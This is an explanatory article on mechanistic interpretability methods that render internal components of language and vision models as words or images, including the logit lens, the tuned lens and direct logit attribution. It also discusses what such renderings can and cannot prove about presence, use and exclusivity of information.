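# Rendering internal components as outputs: how far decoded words and generated images show what a neural network encodes

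## What rendering a component means and what it is asked to prove

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through calculations on long lists of numbers, and the intermediate lists mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies these calculations, often convert part of a network's internal state into a ranking of words, a sentence or an image that a person can inspect. Such a conversion is a rendering, and the part converted is a component.

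Renderings often serve as evidence. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) looked for separate parts of an image-and-text model's internal space that handle spelling and visual appearance. They ran retrieval benchmarks and also wrote that "we verify our findings by applying the probed model to generate images". By this reasoning, a picture of peas without the letters P-E-A-S suggests that the isolated part encodes how peas look and leaves out the spelling. But a separate image generator produced the picture, so a further argument is needed to infer from it what the network encodes.

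### Activations, directions and subspaces

A network computes in layers. For a given input, each layer produces a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called its activation. A language model has one activation per layer for every position in the text.

Early work tried to interpret single neurons, each of which corresponds to one coordinate of an activation h. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also began to look for directions. A direction is a vector φ in the same space as h, usually of length 1. The projection of h onto φ, written φᵀh, measures how strongly h contains that direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. If h = (3, 4) and φ = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The projection onto (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to φ, is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. So h lies entirely along φ, which neither coordinate alone would show.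 In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation and list counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. Projecting h onto a subspace keeps the part of h that lies in it and discards the rest. If those directions are perpendicular unit vectors and form the columns of a matrix B, the part kept is BBᵀh and the part discarded is h − BBᵀh. Both parts are vectors in the original space, so a researcher can feed either to a tool built for whole activations.

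### The residual stream and the unembedding

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, count four tokens in "Colosseum" for the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The transformer maps each token to a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts: attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. After L layers the vector at a position is therefore a sum,

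h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L),

where h_0 is the token's starting vector.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. They say a layer reads from the stream when its weights multiply the current vector, and writes to the stream when it adds its result. Because the stream is a sum, each head's output is a separate term that researchers can examine on its own. A single head operates on a comparatively small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and what it writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in some neurons and heads, which seemed to free up space by reading a piece of information and writing out its negative.

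After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a prediction. It has one row per token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of a row with the final vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. (Transformers also rescale the vectors along the way, which simplified accounts leave out.) The same arithmetic works on a vector from an earlier layer, and applying it there is a shortcut known as the logit lens.

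### CLIP

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space. Its two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, each end in a linear map into this space, where CLIP rescales every vector to length 1. The dot product of an image vector and a text vector is then their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

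CLIP was trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. Each batch held N = 32,768 pairs, and training raised the similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N mismatched ones. A photograph of a playground and the words "a playground" therefore have nearby vectors. CLIP does not generate images, but it can score how well a picture fits a target vector, and a separate image generator can adjust its picture until the score is high.

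### From component to readable output

In each of these methods, a researcher isolates a component and passes it to a decoder, and a person judges the output. The decoder may be the network's own unembedding, a second language model that writes sentences, or an image generator. In feature visualization, an optimizer that searches for the input that activates a unit most strongly serves as the decoder.

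The output depends on the component, the decoder, whatever replaces the parts the researcher removed, and the choice of examples. More generally, the first principle in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is that, before inferring any mechanism, researchers should ask how much of the interpretation depends on how they measured.

A rendering is supposed to show what the component itself contributes to the output. A simple check is to change the component and keep everything else fixed. If a random vector of the same length yields an equally convincing output, the component contributed little to it.

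A decoder's output partly reflects the decoder's own training. Northeastern's *Week 1*, the opening unit of a university course on interpretability, gives an example. When a multilingual model translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the unembedding renders its middle layers as English words. The model may pass through English, but the unembedding was trained on mostly English data and may simply turn almost any vector into English tokens more readily than into others. A decoder can also hide a real relationship between components. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, examined pairs in which one component supplies input to the other. Scoring the supplier through the unembedding and the receiver in its own layer's coordinates gave a correlation of −0.02. Scoring both in the receiver's coordinates raised the correlation to +0.28, and the pairs beat a random control of equal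 size in 76 percent of cases.

Decoders are designed for whole activations of ordinary size in their ordinary context, and an isolated component differs in all three respects. Researchers replace the removed parts with zeros, the mean activation over many inputs, or random noise with the layer's usual statistics, and these choices can give different results. The component's length also matters. If a projection keeps a piece of a CLIP vector only 0.1 long, rescaling it to length 1 multiplies everything in it by ten, including noise. Some methods also change the context by inserting an activation into an unrelated prompt and letting a language model continue the text. Barez and colleagues warn that this can push the model's internal state outside the range that occurred in training, so that the text distorts or omits part of what the activation held.

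Researchers select what to show at every stage, from the component and the layer to the one image out of many that they publish. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often show carefully selected cases without failures, coverage statistics or a comparison with random activations. The comparison matters because automatically written explanations of components can score highly even on random structure, according to evidence cited by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

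### Presence, use and exclusivity

Suppose a component renders as the word "cat". A reader may draw three conclusions, which papers do not always distinguish. The presence claim is that information about cats can be recovered from the component. The use claim is that the network's output depends on that information. The exclusivity claim is that the component carries no other information.

A rendering comes closest to supporting a claim of presence, provided that the decoder did not supply the content itself. For probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from activations, the standard control is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. If the first probe scores 90 percent and the second scores 85, most of the first probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity. A failed rendering proves little about absence.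 Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. A component can likewise hold structure that the chosen decoder cannot show.

The distinction between containing information and using it predates the study of language models. Neuroscientists decode what an animal is seeing from its brain activity, but *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) cautions that successful decoding shows only that the information is there. Calling it a representation adds the claim that other brain regions read it out, with effects on later processing and behaviour. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical account, similarly requires that a system be able to use the information, as a person uses a map of Toronto to navigate. In a vision model that counts objects, Huang and Chang (2025)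 found that decodability and use can each occur without the other (*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*).

The use claim is about what would happen to the output if the information were different, so testing it requires an intervention. Observation is not enough, because an activation may predict the output only because an earlier layer influences both. An intervention changes the component, keeps the input and all earlier computation fixed, and lets the later layers run, so any change in the output must have passed through the component. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher copies one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the answer in the new context. An intervention can also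 remove the part of an activation h that lies along a direction w, by replacing h with h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²)w. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) repeats this kind of edit until a linear probe can no longer find singular-or-plural information, then measures how the model's performance on number agreement changes.

Interventions can also mislead. If the output stays the same, the network may still have been using the information, since a second copy elsewhere can take over. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A change in the output can also make a part seem more important than it is. Suddenly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain stops the bird's singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region, apparently because sudden silencing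 also disrupts circuits downstream. Joshi and colleagues therefore conclude only that if editing a layer changes how often a model refuses requests, the edit affects refusal under the tested conditions. Whether this is the model's refusal mechanism, and whether the effect carries over to new kinds of prompt, remain open questions.

Exclusivity is the hardest of the claims to establish, and a rendering gives it almost no support. A word list can contain only words from the vocabulary, and a picture can show only what the generator can draw, so both omit anything else in the component without indicating that it is missing. Testing exclusivity requires checking behaviours that the component should not affect. Barez and colleagues define a specificity score for this as the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours.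 For example, an effect of 0.6 on the target and 0.2 on each of two controls gives a score of 0.6. Even a perfect score does not rule out effects on behaviours outside the chosen set.

### A worked example

A model small enough to calculate by hand can show how the claims differ. Its vocabulary has two tokens, "cat" and "dog", and its hidden state has three coordinates. The unembedding takes the logit for "cat" from coordinate 1 and for "dog" from coordinate 2, and ignores coordinate 3. Just before the last layer, the hidden state is h = (2, 0, 1.5).

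Decoding h at this point gives logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 88 percent.

The last layer then erases coordinate 1 and adds twice coordinate 3 to coordinate 2. The state becomes (0, 3, 1.5), which gives logits of 0 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". The model outputs "dog" with probability e³ / (e³ + e⁰) = 20.09 / 21.09, or about 95 percent.

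Now remove one coordinate at a time by setting it to zero before the last layer runs.

| State before the last layer | Early decoding | State after the last layer | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1.5), intact | "cat", 88% | (0, 3, 1.5) | "dog", 95% |
| (0, 0, 1.5), coordinate 1 removed | tie, 50% each | (0, 3, 1.5) | "dog", 95% |
| (2, 0, 0), coordinate 3 removed | "cat", 88% | (0, 0, 0) | tie, 50% each |

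Coordinate 1 renders as "cat", but removing it leaves the output unchanged. Removing coordinate 3, which renders as no word at all, destroys the answer. As a rendering of the whole hidden state, "cat" is right about presence, because coordinate 1 holds a 2 that the unembedding maps to "cat". It is wrong about use, because the output doesn't depend on that coordinate, and wrong about exclusivity, because the same state also contains the number that decides the answer.

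The example also shows how much depends on choices made outside the component. A different decoder, which runs the last layer's arithmetic before applying the unembedding, renders coordinate 3 on its own, (0, 0, 1.5), as "dog" at 95 percent and coordinate 1 on its own as nothing. With the original decoder, the result still depends on the fill-in value. If coordinate 3 is replaced with its average over many inputs instead of with zero, and that average is 1, the model still outputs "dog", at 88 percent. If the average is 1.5, the intervention has no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the coordinate does not matter. The choice of examples can also mislead. For an input that produces the state (0, 2, 1.5), early decoding and the finished model both give "dog", so a paper that printed only such inputs would make the early readout look dependable.

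Real transformers contain something close to this erasing layer. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied an attention head in the first layer of GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. The head's output stayed almost intact in the residual stream through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 90 percent of it. When Janiak and colleagues blocked those six heads from reading the first-layer head's output, most of the erasure disappeared.

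They then multiplied the early head's output by the unembedding, the usual way to estimate which words a head promotes. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom", and the head's score showed it favouring "bottom" over "top". To test whether this preference came from the prompt, they replaced the head's input with 300 samples of unrelated text. The score hardly changed. The same replacement drastically changed the scores of four other heads that had scored highly on their test prompts, as expected of heads that respond to the prompt. The early head's output happens to align with the unembedding row for "bottom", whatever the text. The result concerns one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues leave open how common such erasure is in larger ones.

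## Decoding a hidden state with the model's own output layer

The early decoding in the three-coordinate example was a miniature logit lens. The method needs no training, because it reuses the output layer that the model already has. A researcher saves the residual stream vector h_ℓ at one position after layer ℓ, then applies the model's final normalization, which rescales the vector to the size that the output layer normally receives, and the unembedding matrix W_U:

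LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ).

The researcher reads off the tokens with the highest logits, usually for every layer and position, and lays them out in a grid. The finished model does nearly the same calculation. If F_k stands for what layer k adds to the stream, the model's own output is

logits = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + … + F_L).

The logit lens therefore amounts to setting everything the later layers add to zero.

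The output layer will not necessarily decode a vector from the middle of a network into anything meaningful. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, offered two reasons why it often does. First, with residual connections, layers only add to the stream, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Second, weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights during training. Roughly speaking, one change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add only 0.1 in total, so training favours many small steps towards the output.

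Neither reason guarantees that this decoding will work. Another model could compute the same function as GPT-2 while every layer first rotated its input. The rotation would preserve all the information, but the unembedding would turn the intermediate vectors into gibberish. An unreadable layer may therefore still hold a good prediction in different coordinates.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

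nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The earliest layers sometimes decoded to nonsense. Somewhat later layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, and from the middle onwards the model's eventual answer was usually among the top candidates. On the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the letters "aut" first led to "oreceptor" and only later to the correct "oregressive". After "175" the lens showed "million", although the model finally predicted a comma and the text continued with "billion".

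How quickly GPT-2 seems to discard its input depends partly on the measure used. nostalgebraist used the KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions match and grows as q departs from p. After one layer, the decoded distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input token, which suggested that GPT-2 works "in predictive space" from the start. Readers pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance and proposed measuring from the input as well. The jump then looked much smaller, and input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000.

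A sensible top token can still fail to predict how a state affects the model's later output. When Lincroft and colleagues ran their Eiffel Tower swap with the layer-20 state at "Tower", the lens ranked "France" first for that state and "Paris" third, but the patched model answered "Paris".

### Where the plain lens breaks down

The logit lens worked less well on other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even with a variant that keeps the model's last layer as part of the decoder. In BLOOM and the small model OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. nostalgebraist had seen the reverse in GPT-2, so lens results from one model could not support a general claim about how transformers treat their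 input.

Belrose and colleagues also measured bias. An unbiased readout would give each token the same average probability over a large body of text as the final layer does. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. At 4 bits, the lens gives a token about one sixteenth of the probability the final layer gives it, on a geometric average weighted by how often the model predicts each token. By the same measure, the outputs of a small Pythia model and one 75 times its size differed by only 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues argue that such a large bias rules out interpreting the layers as successive beliefs updated on evidence, because a rational agent's beliefs should not shift in a predictable direction.

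One problem is representational drift, in which the same information can take a different form at different depths. To measure drift, Belrose and colleagues compared layers' covariance matrices, which record how the coordinates of a layer's vectors vary together. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with extreme variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. After they removed those two, similarity still declined smoothly with the distance between layers. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, the only layer whose coordinates the unembedding fits.

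### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to train a small correction for each layer and leave the model itself unchanged. The tuned lens is

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

The matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. The vector b_ℓ stands in for the average contribution of the skipped layers, which the plain lens sets to zero. Training minimizes the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. The target is the model's own output rather than the correct next word, which removes one pressure on the lens to learn facts absent from the model. A_ℓ starts as the identity matrix and b_ℓ as zero, so the tuned lens begins as a plain one. Training runs for 250 steps, or about 65 million tokens.

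The corrected lens had much lower bias than the plain lens, and lower perplexity in every model family that Belrose and colleagues plotted. Perplexity measures how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token. A value of 20 is equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. A correction trained for one layer also worked on neighbouring layers with little loss. The loss grew as the layers' covariances became less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78), which is expected if the corrections mainly compensate for drift.

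Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model, since better prediction alone does not show this. They first searched for the directions in the hidden state that most changed the lens's output when the activation along them was replaced with its average value. They then made the same replacements in the model's hidden state and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

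The second test, in Pythia 160M, replaced the ten most important directions with their values from another text and checked whether the lens's prediction and the model's changed in the same way. Agreement was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the plain one at all layers, and it rose with depth for both. These results are good evidence that the tuned lens draws on information the model uses, but they don't show whether the layer had already turned that information into the word the lens displays.

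### What a trained map can add

In the toy model from the previous section, a tuned lens can predict the output correctly without showing what the model has computed so far. The model's last layer, which turns an early "cat" into "dog", is linear, so the lens can learn that step exactly, with a matrix that sends (x, y, z) to (0, y + 2z, z). It would then decode the early state as "dog" too, which matches the model's output perfectly. But the lens converts coordinate 3 to "dog" before the model's last layer has run.

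The constant b_ℓ can contribute even more. If a layer held no information about the next token, the best lens would ignore the state and always give the model's average output, with common words such as "the" near the top. The readout would look reasonable even though none of it came from the layer. Feeding the lens an average activation, or one from an unrelated text, gives a baseline for detecting this.

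The decoded words also depend on the text used for fitting. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted maps related to the tuned lens on English text and on Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B. The top tokens differed on 94 percent of 80 prompts at layer 24 and on 24 percent at layer 29. A control with the Jacobian lens, a different fitted readout, suggests that chance variation between text samples explains little of this difference. In Ministral-3-8B, two Jacobian lens fits on separate samples of the same language disagreed on 1 to 10 percent of prompts, depending on the layer, while English and Chinese fits disagreed on 64 to 100 percent.

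### English words in Llama-2's middle layers

The best-known disputed inference from the logit lens concerns which language a multilingual model works in. English made up 89.7 percent of the training text of Meta's Llama-2 models, and Chinese 0.13 percent. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave these models prompts with one obvious next word in a language other than English. The tasks were translating a word after four worked examples, repeating a word, and filling a gap in a sentence. For the Chinese version, they chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so that they could read both probabilities directly from the lens. They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output, here Chinese, and would therefore "optimize away" any English in the intermediate layers.

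In the 70-billion-parameter model, translation into Chinese went through three phases. Up to layer 40 of 80, the decoded distribution was close to uniform. From layer 41 to layer 70, it strongly favoured the correct word in English, and the Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. French, German and Russian showed the same sequence, as did the unrelated model Mistral-7B.

Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that Llama-2 translates into English and works from there. They measured how much of a hidden state h points towards the token vectors u_t (the rows of the unembedding) at all, with a quantity that they call token energy:

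E(h)² = average of cos²(h, u_t) over tokens t ÷ average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over pairs of tokens.

A typical token vector scores about 100 percent. The hidden states scored around 20 percent until layer 70, then rose to 30 percent as Chinese replaced English in the decoded words. So most of the state in the English phase lay in directions that hardly affect the lens. The paper proposed that the middle layers hold abstract concepts, and that the vector for a concept lies nearer to its English word than to its Chinese one.

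### What could separate the explanations

Northeastern's course sets this result as an exercise: students must design experiments to tell a real English working language from a biased decoder and from an artefact of tokenization. Wendler and colleagues' shared concepts make a fourth candidate. The four have different consequences:

- If the model works from an English word, interventions on English content should carry over to the answer in other languages, and do so better than interventions built from those languages.
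- If it works from a shared concept, a researcher should be able to change the concept and the output language independently, and a concept vector averaged over several languages should still work.
- If the decoder is biased, a different decoder should give a different language for the same state.
- If tokenization is responsible, English should disappear for words that have a single token of their own.

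Wendler and colleagues' data suggest that tokenization does not fully explain why English comes first, because English led in the Chinese translation and gap-filling tasks even though every Chinese word was a single token. Tokenization does seem to affect the size of the effect. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English or faster. With Russian words, just 13 percent of which were single tokens, English still rose first. Vocabulary can also make the decoded language hard to identify. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) reports fragments of romanized words (words from other scripts spelled in Latin letters) in the last ten layers of the models it covers, so Latin letters in a readout are not always English.

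A biased decoder cannot be the whole explanation either. A general preference for English tokens would not pick out "flower" from thousands of other English words, so the state must contain some information about flowers. The preference could still explain why "flower" outranks its Chinese equivalent, and He and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility. They decoded the same states of Qwen3.5-9B with a Jacobian lens fitted on English text and with one fitted on Chinese text. For 39 of their 80 prompts, the English-fitted lens gave mostly Latin script across layers and the Chinese-fitted lens gave mostly Chinese script. The plain lens isn't fitted on any text, so this doesn't directly test Wendler and colleagues' finding, but it shows that one state can be decoded into two languages.

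He and colleagues broke each row of the unembedding into a sum of a few directions shared among tokens. With the maps related to the tuned lens, the English and Chinese fits disagreed on the top token for 78 percent of prompts at layer 26, but for 60 percent of prompts the same shared direction contributed most to both top scores. This would be expected if the state holds a concept and the decoder strongly influences the language of the word.

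### Interventions from 2025 and 2026

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) makes the fullest case that multilingual models use English as a working language. Schut, Gal and Farquhar had four models write whole sentences and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the decoded layers. For Mandarin, the rate ranged from 71 percent in Gemma-2-27B, trained mainly on English, to 41 percent in Aya-23-35B, trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but function words such as prepositions rarely did in Aya and Llama-3.1-70B.

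Unlike these counts, Schut and colleagues' second experiment does not depend on the unembedding. They steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector to the activations, and counted a success when the target word appeared in coherent output. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language. This is evidence that English has a privileged place inside these models, but it is as consistent with a shared concept space biased towards English as with English being the models' working language. English vectors might also work better because a model trained mostly on English represents English sentences more precisely.

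It remains unsettled how much the tilt depends on the training data. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first word of a model's written reasoning and found that Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens at an earlier layer than two models adapted to Japanese did. However, *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites work from 2025 that found representations shared across languages to be largely independent of the mix of languages in training.

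Activation patching can test for a shared concept directly. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-2-7B on two translation prompts, one calling for the Italian word for "book" and the other for the Chinese word for "lemon". They copied the last position's state from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied at layers 0 to 11, the model still gave "lemon" in Chinese. Between layers 12 and 16 it gave "limone", Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 17 it gave "libro", Italian for "book". Language and concept therefore enter the state at different depths, and a researcher can change the language without changing the concept.

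Dumas and colleagues then replaced the concept's representation with its average over several source languages. Translation improved, and the model could write a definition of the averaged concept. If concepts existed only in language-specific versions, the average should have been a useless mixture. The order in which language and concept appear may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order.

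Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, added the controls needed to tell a language signal from a translated sentence. They paired a translation that a model does badly, such as Kashmiri into Chinese, with a translation of the same sentence that it does well, such as Hindi into English. Then they copied the last position's state from the good run into the bad one. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying at layers 15 and 16 switched the output to English in 68 to 94 percent of cases. The effect was the same whether the copied state came from the same sentence, a different sentence or an average over many. So at layer 16 the state supplied a preference for English and almost nothing about what to say.

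Content followed one layer later. On a multiple-choice reading test, copying in the state from a run on the same question gave 22 percent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17, while copying states from other questions left accuracy near chance. Signals for specific languages other than English mostly took effect only at layers 22 to 24, and the effect was weak. Switches from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish, for example, peaked at 12 percent. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order at different depths, though less sharply in Llama. Decoding the layers with the plain logit lens gave broadly similar results.

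The early signal that Qian and Scherrer call an English default came from prompts ending with the label "English:", so the experiment shows that an instruction to write English takes effect early. It does not show that a run with a Chinese target passes through the same state without intervention. The lack of content at that stage is also evidence against the model completing an English translation that later layers convert. Together with the averaging result of Dumas and colleagues, it supports the view that the model uses concepts shared across languages, with a bias towards English wording.

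## Reading single neurons, attention heads and directions as words

The logit lens decodes a whole hidden state, to which many heads and layers have contributed, so its output doesn't show which of them supplied a word. To find out, researchers apply the same output layer to one component at a time.

### Direct logit attribution

Write the final vector in the residual stream as r = C_1 + C_2 + … + C_n, with one term for each attention head and MLP layer and one for the token's starting vector. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, so every component should have its own share of every logit. The normalization step complicates this, because it divides r by a number that depends on all the components together. In many models this number is the root mean square of the d coordinates:

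σ(r) = √((r_1² + … + r_d²) / d).

The usual solution is to run the model once, record σ(r) for the finished vector, and treat it as a constant. The share of component i in the logit of token t is then

DLA_i(t) = u_t · (G C_i) / σ(r),

where u_t is the token's row in the unembedding and G multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. Added up over all components, these shares give the model's actual logit. Researchers call the method direct logit attribution.

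Holding σ(r) fixed preserves the differences in strength between heads. The plain logit lens would recalculate σ from the single head's output, scaling even a tiny contribution up to the size of a full state. The order of the tokens would stay the same, but every head would appear equally strong.

Raising all logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers either subtract the average logit or compare two tokens. If a head adds 1.2 to the logit for "Paris" and 0.9 to the logit for "Rome", it raises "Paris" by 0.3 relative to "Rome". *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used such differences to trace errors GPT-2 small makes when predicting the third letter of an acronym. The model often failed when that letter was A or S, and the attribution identified one head, the tenth in layer 10, as the main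 source.

The number measures a component's direct effect, which is the contribution that goes straight from its output to the unembedding. It excludes effects that run through later layers. A head that writes at an earlier position in the text has no direct effect on the next word, because only another attention head can carry its output to the last position.

Direct logit attribution's contributions add up to the correct total, but the method credits the last component that handled the information. In the three-coordinate model from the first section, the last layer turned (2, 0, 1.5) into (0, 3, 1.5) by adding (−2, 3, 0). The method credits that layer with all 3 points for "dog" and gives coordinate 3 no credit, although the layer would have written nothing for "dog" without that coordinate.

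### Value vectors and learned directions

The same multiplication works on a model's weights, without running the model on any text. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) write the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + …, with m_i = f(x · k_i).

The key vector k_i and the function f determine how strongly neuron i activates for the input x. The neuron adds its value vector v_i, scaled by its activation m_i, to the stream. Leaving normalization aside, this multiplies the probability of token t by exp(m_i u_t · v_i), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If u_t · v_i is 0.5 and the activation is 2, the factor is e, or about 2.7. Since m_i is the same for every token, v_i alone determines the order in which a positive activation promotes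 them.

Geva and colleagues tested how often the resulting lists make sense by drawing ten random value vectors per layer from GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model whose tokens are whole words. Graduate students in language processing looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and marked every pattern that covered at least four of them, such as mammals or past-tense verbs. These patterns covered 55.1 percent of the listed tokens for WikiLM and 37 percent for GPT-2. The top tokens for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

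Four tokens out of 30 is a low threshold, and the students also found patterns for 22.7 percent (WikiLM) and 16 percent (GPT-2) of the tokens from random vectors with matching statistics. Patterns of meaning were much rarer in the random lists, covering 4 percent of the tokens in GPT-2, against 24.9 percent for the real vectors. On average, nearly two thirds of the tokens in a real GPT-2 list fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues suspect that the students missed some patterns, because many tokens are fragments of words and some patterns require unusual knowledge, such as "villages in Europe near rivers".

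Complete MLP outputs were harder to read than single value vectors. In GPT-2, the students could place only 11.8 percent of the outputs' top tokens, excluding lists of punctuation and very common words. A layer adds thousands of value vectors at once, so a readable list for one of them is weak evidence of what the layer contributed to a particular prediction.

Geva and colleagues found support for some of the lists by intervening on GPT-2. They picked ten value vectors whose lists contained words such as "safe", "thank" and "peaceful", and fixed their activations at 3, an unusually high value, while the model continued prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, and perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. They also tested ten other vectors, chosen at random from those whose lists an automatic toxicity rating scored as harmless. These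 lowered the share only to 52.7 percent, so the specific words on the lists seem to matter. The vectors may play a different role at ordinary activations.

Researchers also decode directions that correspond to no single neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, has an encoder vector that determines when it activates and a decoder vector that it adds to the sum. Multiplying the decoder vector by the unembedding gives the feature's top tokens.

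A direction can also be computed by subtracting one average activation from another. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into the written reasoning of several models and kept the cases where the reasoning stayed wrong but the final answer was right. They took the average activation over those answers and subtracted the average over answers that followed correct reasoning. In Qwen3-4B, the top tokens for the difference were "wrongly" and "Nope", and in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model the top token was "Wait".

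Phan and colleagues call this direction a critique vector. The word list only weakly supports the name, since "really" and "that" rank fourth and fifth for Qwen3-4B, and only 0.19 logits separate the first token from the seventh. Steering provides better evidence, because adding the direction to the activations made the models better at identifying mistakes and subtracting it made them worse.

### When later heads erase an earlier output

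Direct logit attribution assumes that whatever a component writes stays in the residual stream until the end. This assumption fails for the early head in GELU-4L from the first section, whose score favoured "bottom" even though six later heads erased most of its output.

Janiak and colleagues used the projection ratio, (a · b) / ‖b‖², to measure how much of the early head's output b remained in a later state a. A ratio of 1 means that all of b remains. After the third layer's attention heads had run, the ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.91 when the erasing heads could not read b.

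Erasure distorts the scores of both the early head and the later ones. Suppose the early head adds 1 to the logit for "bottom" and the later heads subtract 0.9 only because they remove the early head's output from the residual stream. They would do much the same for a prompt about something else. But the attribution shows one head promoting "bottom" and several suppressing it, which a reader could mistake for a sign that the model found evidence for and against the word in the prompt.

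Janiak and colleagues measured this on ordinary text, using 30 samples of the model's training data and comparing the two most likely next tokens at every position. They ran the model with and without the early head's output available to the erasing heads, and counted as erasure the difference in what those heads wrote. The early head's contribution to the gap between the two tokens correlated at −0.70 with the erasure's contribution. On average, the erasure cancelled about 61 percent of what the early head appeared to contribute.

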